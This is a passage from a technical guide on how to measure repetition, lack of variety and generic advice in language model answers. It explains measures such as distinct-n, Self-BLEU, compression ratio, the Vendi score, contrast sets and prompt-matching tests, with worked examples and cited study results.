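Answers to different phrasings vary partly because of the wording, so the tester has to collect them separately from repeated runs of one prompt. Suppose 20 runs of one prompt produce only three different slogans. If 20 phrasings produce nine, rewording the request will help a user who wants something new, but if they also produce three, it won't. A tester who mixed all 40 answers together couldn't tell which was the case.

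A fair comparison needs the same number of answers, the same temperature and the same length limit in both samples. Each run also has to start a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave much more varied answers when their earlier answers were in the conversation and the user asked for a different one. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) matched their samples well. They had answers from 173 students about five American cities, so they collected about 173 model answers for each combination of model, task, temperature and prompting strategy.

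### Inside one answer

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words or tokens. "Very good and very good and very good" has eight words and so seven two-word sequences, but only three of the seven are different. The share of distinct sequences is

Dₙ = number of different n-grams / (length − n + 1)

which gives D₂ = 3/7, D₃ = 3/6 and D₄ = 3/5. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a repetition measure that subtracts one such share from 1. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine three lengths:

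repetition = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

The example scores 1 − 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.87. Eshra and colleagues studied rare failures by sending models strings of mostly meaningless characters, and counted tokens instead of words. They classed an answer as degenerate if it scored at least 0.99. If the three shares are equal, an answer reaches that threshold when about 22% or fewer of its sequences are distinct.

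Two examples fell on unexpected sides of the threshold. Qwen3.5-9B wrote 20,000 tokens of lines like "Wait, I'll check if I should mention the possibility of spam", changing a few words each time, but scored 0.9899, just below the threshold. GPT-OSS-20B wrote only 636 tokens, repeating the word "Short" many times in a row before sensibly asking for clarification, and scored 0.991, above the threshold. The score is therefore good for finding answers to read, but one threshold can't separate harmless repetition from serious failures.

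Long answers also tend to score higher even when they are well written, because common sequences such as "of the" recur. To correct for this, the tester can score every stretch of 200 words separately and report the average and the highest score. The highest score also reveals a loop at the end of an otherwise normal answer. If the model's reasoning is visible, it needs its own score. In one example from Eshra and colleagues, a model produced over 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning and then a short, ordinary reply.

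### Shared wording in a set of answers

The simplest measure for a set of answers is distinct-n, from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015):

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in all the answers / total number of words

A higher score means more varied wording. Here are three invented slogans for a bakery:

1. Fresh bread baked every day
2. Fresh bread baked every morning
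3. Your birthday cake starts here

Each slogan has four two-word sequences. The first contributes four different ones, the second adds only "every morning", and the third adds four more. Distinct-2 is the nine different sequences divided by the 15 words, or 0.60. Many later papers divide by the number of n-grams instead, which gives 9/12, or 0.75. A tester should state which version they used.

Self-BLEU, from *Texygen* (2018), measures overlap between answers, so a higher score means less variety. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures the share of a text's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also appear in reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the other answers as the references. Four of the five words in the first slogan appear in another slogan, and so do three of its four two-word sequences. BLEU combines these shares as √(4/5 × 3/4) = 0.77. The second slogan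 also scores 0.77 and the third scores 0, so Self-BLEU, the average, is 0.52.

That number depends heavily on the settings. In *Texygen*'s results, one text generator scored 0.95 with sequences of up to two words and 0.49 with up to five. Comparing the slogans in pairs, instead of each one with all the others at once, would halve the score to 0.26. The score also depends on the number of answers, because each added answer is one more that the others could match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the original paper doesn't make clear how many sentences it used.

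The compression ratio is much faster to calculate. The tester joins all the answers into one file and compresses it with a program such as gzip, which shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

If 30,000 bytes shrink to 12,000, the compression ratio is 2.5, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, about 5,500 words of English, so it misses repeats that are further apart. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared these and other measures on news summaries. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the measures that count n-grams, so reporting both adds little. Self-BLEU was more independent, but by the paper's estimate, it and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 texts.

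All these measures miss ideas repeated in different words. In the next table, the second set replaces "Fresh bread baked every morning" with "We bake new loaves daily". The third set is random words, such as "purple seven ladder because soup", with no word used twice.

| Set of three slogans | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Usable ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies and one other | 0.60 | 0.52 | 2 |
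| Two paraphrases and one other | 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| Random words | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third sets both get the best possible scores for their length. Similarly, in the paper that introduced distinct-n, human judges preferred the new method's replies to those of an older chat system built from translation software, even though the older system had a higher distinct-2 (0.35, compared with 0.27).

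### Correcting for length

Text length can change these scores as much as repetition does. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* calculated the compression ratio for 500 news articles and their summaries, first using the full texts and then after cutting every text about the same article to the length of the shortest.

| Text | Average words | Ratio in full | Ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
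| Whole article | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of the article | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Journalist's summary | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summary | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 summary | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM summary | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

Whole articles appear more repetitive than their first three sentences, but the difference disappears when the texts are the same length. Matching the lengths also changes the ranking of the models, with Llama 2 replacing StableLM as the most repetitive-looking model.

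Cutting the longer texts keeps only their beginnings. Stock openings then make up more of what remains, which may explain Llama 2's high score, and the score misses any repetition near the end. It is better to ask for the same length in every prompt, such as "in about 100 words", and cut only to remove any remaining differences in length. The tester should also report the average length before cutting.

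Answers that reach the length limit should be counted separately. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, flagged an answer as cut off if it used at least 80% of the limit and did not end with punctuation. This rule flagged 4% to 16% of GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, depending on the topic, but under 0.5% for every other model. They also removed texts stuck in loops, about 1.6% of the total, before measuring vocabulary. Removing loops was sensible for a study of writing style, but a test of repetition should report them, because they are one of the faults it is meant to detect.

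### Similarity of meaning

To catch paraphrases, a tester can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of *n* answers is

average similarity = sum of the similarities / (n(n − 1)/2)

Jiang and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair among 50 answers to each of 100 prompts, or 1,225 pairs per prompt. Random pairs from their whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which they present only as a guide to the scale. As with paraphrased prompts, a shared topic raises the similarity even when the ideas differ, so an average of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar varied answers to the same prompt would be.

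Some similarity measures barely respond to differences between texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports that one of them, BERTScore, averaged between 0.67 and 0.70 for every source of news text, human or machine.

An average can also hide clusters of duplicates. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, estimates the effective number of different answers. The tester puts the similarities in a table with a row and a column for each answer, then divides every entry by the number of answers. Standard software calculates the table's eigenvalues, *n* numbers that add up to 1. When the answers form separate groups of identical texts, the eigenvalues that aren't zero are simply the groups' shares of the answers. The score is

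Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues and any zeros contribute nothing. It ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If *s* is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is

exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) = exp(0.325) = 1.38

The two answers therefore count as about 1.4 different ones. If ten answers fall into two groups of five, with identical answers within each group and nothing in common between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5 and eight zeros, and the score is exp(ln 2), or 2. If nine of the ten answers are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is again about 1.4.

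In the example with two equal groups, 20 of the 45 pairs are identical, so the average similarity is 0.44. Ten answers with a similarity of 0.44 for every pair have the same average but a Vendi score of 6. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among programs that generate molecules. One ranked among the most diverse by average similarity but last by Vendi score, because it had produced clusters of exact duplicates.

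The Vendi score also depends on the number of answers. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.4 for two answers, 2.4 for ten and 3.5 for fifty, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

The choice of similarity measure affects the Vendi score even more. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions that people had written for the same photograph. With a similarity measure that counted shared n-grams, the average score was 4.88 out of 5. A measure based on embeddings would probably give a much lower score. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can score as highly diverse, so the Vendi score needs to be paired with a separate measure of quality.

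*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the score called the order. Lower orders give rare answers more weight. For nine identical answers and one unrelated one, the score is 1.9 at order 0.1, 1.4 at order 1 (the standard score), and 1.1 at infinite order, where it equals one divided by the largest eigenvalue. The paper recommends infinite order for detecting duplicates and an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring variety. The standard score is a reasonable compromise for a tester who wants only one number.

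### Grouping equivalent answers

NoveltyBench measures variety by sorting answers into groups. Zhang and colleagues put two answers in different groups only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore go in the same group.

The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, then trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. A program then compares each of a model's ten answers in turn with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The score is the number of groups, which the paper calls distinctₖ for *k* answers. It is unrelated to distinct-n, despite the similar name.

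This approach comes closer than word counts to measuring what users care about, and the trained model agreed with the human labels better than BLEU or BERTScore did. But it still made many mistakes, with the paper giving its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

Such errors can narrow the range of group counts. Suppose the program misjudges 20% of comparisons, independently, both when answers are equivalent and when they are different. Ten equivalent answers would then form about two groups on average instead of one, and ten completely different answers would form about 5.5 instead of ten. The 5.5 figure is probably too low, because one model in the study averaged 6.7 groups. The counts are still useful for comparing models, but they are not an exact number of ideas. A tester with only a few hundred answers can group them by hand, or use an LLM judge and check a sample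 of its decisions.

To keep nonsense from counting as variety, Zhang and colleagues also score the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, using a model trained to predict human preferences. An answer that repeats an earlier one gets zero. They assume that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers count less:

utility = Σ 0.8^(i−1) × qualityᵢ × newᵢ / Σ 0.8^(i−1)

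where newᵢ is 1 if answer *i* starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three answers have quality 8, 7 and 5, and the second repeats the first. The weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, so the utility is (8 + 0 + 3.2) / 2.44 = 4.6. If the second answer had been new, it would have been 6.9.

Including quality in the score can change which model ranks higher. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.7 groups and a utility of 2.8, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged fewer groups (5.2) but a higher utility (3.8). The combined score doesn't show whether a model lost points for repetition or for poor answers, so the tester should report the number of groups beside it.

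### Repeated sentence structures

Answers can also feel repetitive when they share neither words nor ideas. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated grammatical patterns. A program labels each word with its part of speech, then searches for common sequences of four to eight labels. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a pattern: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The researchers call these patterns templates, but they are different from the prompt templates in earlier sections.

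Shaib and colleagues report three measures:

- the share of texts that contain at least one common pattern
- the number of patterns per word
- the compression ratio of the part-of-speech labels

Researchers had models summarise film reviews and looked for the 100 most common patterns in each model's output. On average, 95% of the models' summaries contained a common six-word pattern, compared with 38% of human texts. The human figure is an average of 46% for professional summaries, which are the fairer comparison, and 29% for the reviews themselves.

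Much of the gap may come from length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a pattern. Although 98% of GPT-4o's film summaries contained a pattern, they had 0.041 patterns per word, close to the 0.040 in human summaries. For news summaries, GPT-4o had twice as many patterns per word as people did. The evidence that models reuse sentence structures more than people do is therefore good for news but mixed for films, where some models had far more patterns per word than people and others had about the same number.

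Repetition also depends on the kind of writing. In reviews of medical evidence, which follow a fixed format, 83% of the human-written texts contained a common pattern. Raising the temperature does not reliably reduce repetition. With one open model, the share of film summaries containing a pattern stayed between 96% and 98% at every sampling setting that Shaib and colleagues tried.

### A procedure for measuring repetition

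The following steps suit a test of repetition among runs and among phrasings.

1. **Collect matched samples.** The tester chooses about 50 open-ended requests, then collects 20 runs of one wording and one run of each of 20 phrasings for every request. All the prompts ask for the same length. The tester counts refusals, cut-off answers and loops separately, because 20 identical refusals would otherwise look like a lack of ideas.

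2. **Measure wording and meaning.** One measure of each is enough. The compression ratio is a good choice for wording, and the Vendi score with embeddings is a good choice for meaning. The number of equivalent groups is better than the Vendi score if someone can check the grouping. If the compression ratio is low and the Vendi score is also low, the model is probably repeating ideas in new words.

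3. **Add two comparisons.** The first is a set of 20 answers that different people wrote to the same request. The second is a set of 20 model answers to unrelated requests, one from each. Both need the same length as the main samples. Here are invented results for average similarity.

| Set of 20 answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Runs of one prompt | 0.85 |
| Phrasings of one request | 0.80 |
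| Different people, same request | 0.55 |
| Unrelated requests | 0.15 |

The people's answers also share the topic, so the topic can explain much of the rise from 0.15 to 0.55, but not the further rise to 0.85, which suggests that the model is repeating itself. Rewording the request reduces the repetition only slightly.

People sometimes give the same answer too. In NoveltyBench, eight people each named a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. They gave seven different names, with two people choosing Maryam Mirzakhani. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably vary more. Random processes also repeat themselves. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die give about eight different numbers on average, so a model that gives eight on that task is repeating numbers about as often as it should.

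Answers from twenty different people are the right comparison if the concern is that many users will receive the same answer. They are less suitable for judging whether one assistant should be consistent. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy would probably name the same car each time.

4. **Calculate an interval by resampling requests.** With 50 requests, a program draws 50 of them at random, allowing the same request to come up more than once, and averages their scores. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. All the answers to a request must stay together. Drawing individual answers with repeats would put artificial duplicates into each set and make the model look more repetitive. Treating every pair as independent would make the interval too narrow, because 20 answers form 190 pairs but are still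 only 20 answers. To compare two models, or runs with phrasings, the program resamples the difference in scores for each request.

If the Vendi score has a standard deviation of 2 across the 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its mean extends about 0.6 either way. As with accuracy scores, adding requests usually narrows the interval more than adding runs does.

5. **Read the most similar pairs.** The tester reads the 20 pairs with the highest similarity, each from a different request, and a few pairs from the middle of the range. Some may match only because both answers copy a sentence from the prompt or end with the same disclaimer. Others may have similar embeddings but opposite advice, such as "buy the house now" and "don't buy the house now". If many of the closest pairs would be useful to the same reader as separate answers, the tester should change the similarity measure before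 reporting a score.

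## Detecting generic answers

A generic answer depends so little on its prompt that it would also suit many other prompts. This is a different fault from repetition. A model that answers "Canberra" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia is repetitive, but its answer isn't generic, because it would be wrong for almost any other question. The nurse in the earlier example, who wants to change careers, might receive twenty quite different pieces of advice that would all suit almost anyone. Comparing them only with each other wouldn't reveal that they are generic.

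The idea comes from research on dull chatbots. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* describes a model trained on film subtitles whose most probable reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know" each time. The model ranked replies by their probability given the message, which favours replies that fit almost anything. The paper proposed ranking them by

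score = log p(reply | message) − log p(reply)

where the second term uses the reply's probability whatever the message. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after "How old are you?" and 0.01 in general, while "Twenty-five" has 0.005 and 0.0001. "I don't know" is the more probable reply, but it scores only 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2), while "Twenty-five" scores 3.9 (the logarithm of 50).

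Quality ratings can fail to detect generic answers. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) tested a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. The raters then judged whether the sensible replies were specific to the conversation. None of the program's replies were, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

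### Variety and information

Information theory separates the two faults with a standard identity:

information shared by prompt and answer = variety over all prompts − variety within a prompt

The mutual information between the prompt X and the answer Z is I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. Eight equally likely answers have an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

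Suppose a tester uses four prompts equally often. One model has two possible answers to each prompt, none shared between prompts, and picks between them at random. Its variety is 3 bits overall (eight answers) and 1 bit within a prompt (two answers). The difference, 2 bits, is the information that prompt and answer share, and it is enough to identify which of the four prompts led to an answer. Another model picks at random from the same eight answers whatever the prompt. Its variety is 3 bits both overall and within a prompt, so the shared information is zero. The table adds the two cases in which a model never varies its answer to a given prompt.

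| | Answers depend on the prompt | Answers ignore the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied within a prompt** | A new slogan each time, always suited to the shop (3 − 1 = 2 bits) | "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and six similar replies, to any question (3 − 3 = 0 bits) |
| **Same every time** | The right capital for each country (2 − 0 = 2 bits) | "It depends on your goals", to any question (0 − 0 = 0 bits) |

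*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives "I haven't a clue" as an example of the fault in the top right cell, which is the easiest to overlook. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this fault template collapse in *RAGEN-2* (2026). They trained small models by trial and error on puzzles, mathematics and similar tasks, and found that the models' written reasoning could stay varied on any one task while depending less and less on the task. Across training runs, an estimate of how much information the reasoning shared with the task had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, while measures of variety had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. These results concern reasoning during training, so they are only indirect evidence about advice.

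Long answers are nearly all unique, so a tester can't calculate their entropy directly, but can do so after sorting them into a few classes. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), a judge model sorted replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit into five approaches, such as comforting, challenging or giving practical guidance. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same reassuring approach, compared with 46.2% of human replies.

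The models used the equivalent of 1.01 to 1.45 approaches, and people used 3.87. The information an approach shares with the situation can't exceed the variety of approaches, so the limit was log₂ 1.45, or about half a bit, for the most varied model and almost 2 bits for people. With other judges, the gap changed in size, but people still showed more variety. More variety doesn't necessarily make replies better. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the human replies, the variety returned, but experienced advice-givers preferred the imitations to the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time.

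### Changing one fact

A contrast set tests genericness most directly, by changing one fact that should alter the advice.

1. For each request, the tester writes a second version with one decisive fact changed, and notes in advance how the advice should differ. For example, the second version might add that the nurse's right to stay in the country depends on the hospital job.
2. The tester writes a third version with an irrelevant change, such as a different town.
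3. The model answers every version in a new conversation, preferably several times.
4. Someone who doesn't know which version led to which answer writes down the main recommendation in each.
5. The tester compares how often the recommendation changed after the decisive change and after the irrelevant one.

*The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) is a good source of decisive facts. Litvak and Liu wrote 30 advice scenarios and, for each one, usually listed two or three facts that could make ordinary advice unsafe. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, these include a heart condition and ongoing pain.

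In one example from *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), a user considering a $20,000 watch loses their job and has $50 to spend, but the model suggests a watch that costs over $5,000. In such cases the fact changes partway through the conversation, so the model may be relying on the earlier fact rather than ignoring the user's situation. Putting each version of the fact in a separate conversation rules out that explanation.

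Unchanging advice can be a good sign. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) replaces the context of a recommendation with eight narrower ones and checks whether the recommendation holds. If it does, that is a reason to trust it. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which facts should change the advice.

### Matching answers to prompts

In a matching test, a grader sees one answer and five prompts, in random order, and picks the prompt that the answer belongs to. A grader who guesses at random is right 20% of the time on average. The test uses the same reasoning as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), which points out that "I don't know" can follow any question, so the question is hard to guess from that answer.

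The four wrong prompts should come from the same field as the right one, because even generic career advice is easy to match to its prompt when the other four prompts ask for recipes. Someone who guesses on 20 answers will get four right on average, and eight or more only 3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues automate the test with a program that calculates how probable a text would be after each prompt in a batch, then checks whether that probability is highest for the text's actual prompt. With 64 prompts, a random guess would be right 1.6% of the time. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so testers without them need a person or another model as the grader.

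### Comparing similarity within and between prompts

The similarity test needs at least two runs of each prompt and one of the similarity measures from the previous section:

gap = average similarity of answers to the same prompt − average similarity of answers to different prompts

A gap close to zero means that answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. The tester should report both averages, because repetition also raises the same-prompt average.

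Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, used a version of this test with human answers as the reference. GPT-4 reviewed papers from Nature journals, and 31% of its comments matched a comment by a given human reviewer of the same paper. When the researchers swapped GPT-4's feedback between papers in the same journal and category, the share fell to 0.4%. For papers from a machine learning conference, it fell from 39% to 4%.

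This is strong evidence that the matching comments were specific to their papers. But the test can't detect a generic comment that human reviewers seldom make, and most of GPT-4's comments didn't match those of the reviewer they were compared with. GPT-4 also commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did, and some of those comments could have been generic.

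Swapping answers between prompts can also show which parts of an answer are generic. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) trains a model on answers shuffled among prompts. Words that the model can still predict are boilerplate, because they don't depend on the prompt.

### Counting recurring phrases

A phrase count finds wording that recurs across unrelated prompts more often than people use it:

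ratio = frequency in the model's answers / frequency in human text

In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in model-written English and 7 times per million in the human reference texts, a ratio of about 32. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the model text and never in the human texts, so its ratio is undefined unless the tester adds a small number to both counts.

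*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) applied the ratio to 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3 12B. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human text. A ratio that large comes from dividing by a tiny human frequency, so its exact value means little.

The number of different prompts that produce a phrase is a better measure of how generic it is than the phrase's total count, because one faulty answer can repeat the phrase hundreds of times. In the Czech part of *AI Koditex*, one of the most frequent four-word sequences was "proti proti proti proti" ("against" four times), which came from a single text in which a Gemini model kept repeating the word.

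People also need to read the resulting list. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that people checked 80 frequent story openers and judged 94% to be clichés and the rest conventions such as "once upon a time".

Ready-made lists of AI phrases go out of date. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tested 18 recent models on 112 writing tasks and found that the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. Like the word counts in the previous section, a phrase count misses generic ideas expressed in new words, so it works best alongside one of the other tests.

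### An example with 20 requests

Suppose a tester collects 20 requests about work and money, each needing different advice. The table gives invented results for one model.

| Test | Result | After masking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advice changed with the decisive fact | 5 of 20 | Not needed | 3 of 20 after an irrelevant change |
| Grader found the right prompt | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 by guessing |
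| Similarity gap | 0.84 − 0.55 = 0.29 | 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06 | 0 if answers ignore the prompt |
| Answers containing "what matters most to you" | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 human answers |

Before masking, the matching and similarity tests suggest that the answers are specific, but the contrast set suggests that they are generic. One of the answers shows why, since it mentions nursing and garden design but gives advice that would fit almost any career change: "Leaving nursing for garden design is a big step. Think about what matters most to you, talk to people who work in garden design, and make a plan before you leave nursing."

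The answer copies the user's nouns into a stock response. A grader can match it to its prompt at a glance, and the copied words make it look different from the other 19 answers. But replacing "nursing" and "garden design" with "teaching" and "law" would make it suit another user just as well.

To remove this effect, the tester masks the answers. A program replaces every noun, verb, adjective and number that also appears in the prompt, in any form, with the same marker, such as X. The example then begins "X X for X X is a big step". The tester repeats the matching and similarity tests on the masked answers. Synonyms can still reveal the prompt, as "healthcare" would for the nurse, so the tester also asks the grader which words led to each choice.

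Masking can also remove real advice. "Don't resign until you have a new visa" loses its main point if the prompt mentions the visa. The masked score will therefore tend to be too low and the unmasked one too high. The contrast set suggests that the masked results are more accurate here, and it is a useful check because copying nouns doesn't change the recommendation.

With only 20 requests, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 20 runs from 9% to 49%, and guessing would produce seven or more correct matches 9% of the time. The tester can conclude that the model usually ignored the decisive fact, but not that its masked answers contain no trace of the prompt.

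Words copied from the prompt can also distort a test of repetition. In most of Roongta and colleagues' email tasks, a model's most common opening greeted the person named in the prompt, as in "hi carol thanks for reaching". These greetings made the model's answers to the same prompt look more alike. Removing greetings and headings lowered every model's score for repeated openings, by 1.2 to 8.7 points out of 100. Mistral Large, the most repetitive model, fell only from 91.2 to 90.0, so greetings and headings explained very little of its repetition.

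### Boilerplate from the first token

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, describe a way to detect some boilerplate replies before the model has written them. They call replies boilerplate if they are interchangeable with others of the same class, as most refusals are. Their method uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to predict what kind of reply will follow, so that a company can stop a boilerplate reply early and save computing costs.

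Researchers assembled about 3,000 chats of four kinds: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. To predict the kind of a new chat, a program finds the three chats of known kind with the most similar first-token probabilities. The predictions were correct for 99.4% to 99.8% of chats with five open models. Accuracy was 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 97.4% for GPT-4o, for which only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens are available.

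These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The labels come mainly from the user's messages, so the program may largely be recognising thank-you notes and harmful requests. The 500 or so thank-you chats also used only 250 different closing messages, so many test chats probably had a near-copy among the known ones.

"Ordinary conversation" includes both tailored and stock advice, so the results don't show that a tester can use first-token probabilities to tell the two apart. A tester could still use the method to set aside refusals and greetings before testing the remaining answers.

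### What readers call slop

"Slop" is a common name for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define it. They identified seven faults from the replies: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries, and judged whether each text was slop overall.

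The editors hardly agreed on the overall label. Cohen's kappa was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors, and a statistic better suited to uncommon labels gave 0.07 to 0.21. They agreed more about where the problems were, with 64% to 80% of one editor's highlighted passages overlapping another's. But unlike kappa, that percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement, and when two people each highlight a lot of text, their highlights will often overlap.

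All seven faults made the label "slop" more likely, and irrelevance, low density and tone were the strongest predictors overall. Slop is therefore a broader category than generic text. It includes irrelevant, empty text, which may well be generic, but also highly specific errors, such as a false quotation from a named scientist.

Language models did poorly as judges of slop. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while human editors labelled about a third, and the models' agreement with the editors was close to chance. But the editors hardly agreed with each other either, so this is weak evidence against the models. It is better evidence that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to measure slop, whether people or models answer it.

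### Asking a judge about specificity

An LLM judge's answer to "Is this answer specific?" depends on how the question is worded, so it is a poor substitute for the tests. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports an average agreement (κ) of only 0.39 between reworded versions of that question, about the same as for judge prompts in general.

People also find it hard to judge whether a reply is specific. In the study by Adiwardana and colleagues, raters agreed on specificity 66% of the time, compared with 76% for whether a reply made sense. A model judge can be wrong even about whether a reply addresses the question. In *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 150 such labels from Llama 3.1 8B. One found 73% of them correct and the other 51%. Stronger judges may do better than this small, old model, but a tester can't know how much better without checking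 their labels.

A judge therefore needs three to five wordings of the question and a set of answers that people have already labelled. About 50 answers would be enough to reveal a bad judge. Some should be stock answers with the user's nouns copied in, because these are the ones it is most likely to get wrong. A more concrete question also helps, such as "Which of these four other users could receive the same advice unchanged, apart from names and job titles?"

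### When a generic answer is right

Some different requests should get nearly the same answer. A model that refuses 20 dangerous requests doesn't need 20 different refusals. Anyone who smells gas should leave the building and call the emergency line, whatever their job or savings. More tailored advice could be worse if it delays those steps.

Questions that lack detail, such as "Should I take this job offer?", are another case. The model can only give general advice, ask for more information or invent the missing facts. Litvak and Liu found that giving models some facts about a user raised the share of answers with fabricated information from 0–1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, depending on the model. A tester who rewards answers just for being specific could therefore reward fabrication.

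The researchers then gave the models a list of the kinds of personal facts that might be missing, such as health, deadlines and dependents. Even without any facts about the user, the models pointed out about twice as many relevant missing facts as before. Harmful advice became less common in all five models, falling from 16.3% to 2.0% of answers for DeepSeek V3 and from 14.3% to 10.3% for Qwen3-235B. A language model did the grading and the users were fictional, so the exact figures are uncertain.

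Before running the tests, the tester should mark the requests for which a standard answer or a clarifying question is right, and score them separately. A clarifying question can itself be generic. "Could you tell me more?" fits any request, while "Have you ever had chest pain when running?" is useful to someone planning a marathon. The contrast set still works for these requests, but the expected results are different. Once the missing details are added, the model should give advice instead of asking a clarifying question. When a user reports smelling gas, changing the user's job in the prompt should not change the answer.

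## How repetitive and alike current models are

Language models give more similar answers to an open-ended request than different people do, and this was still true of models from early 2026. The size of the gap is less certain, because any two answers to the same request tend to get a high similarity score.

### Similarity between answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models at temperature 1 on 100 requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page. For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. Average similarity was only slightly lower for requests that at least one of three people thought had over 20 reasonable answers (0.80) than for the rest (0.84).

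Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a similar test on 15 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote metaphors about 12 topics, and their answers were about as similar to one another as those in the original study. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared 23 open models with people on 390 requests in 13 languages, using 50 answers from each model and about three human answers per request.

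All three teams used the same embedding model, so their results are roughly comparable, although the requests differed.

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same request | 0.81 to 0.86 | All three |
| Different models, same request | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models' answers with different ideas, same request | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
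| Different people, same request | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models' answers to unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |

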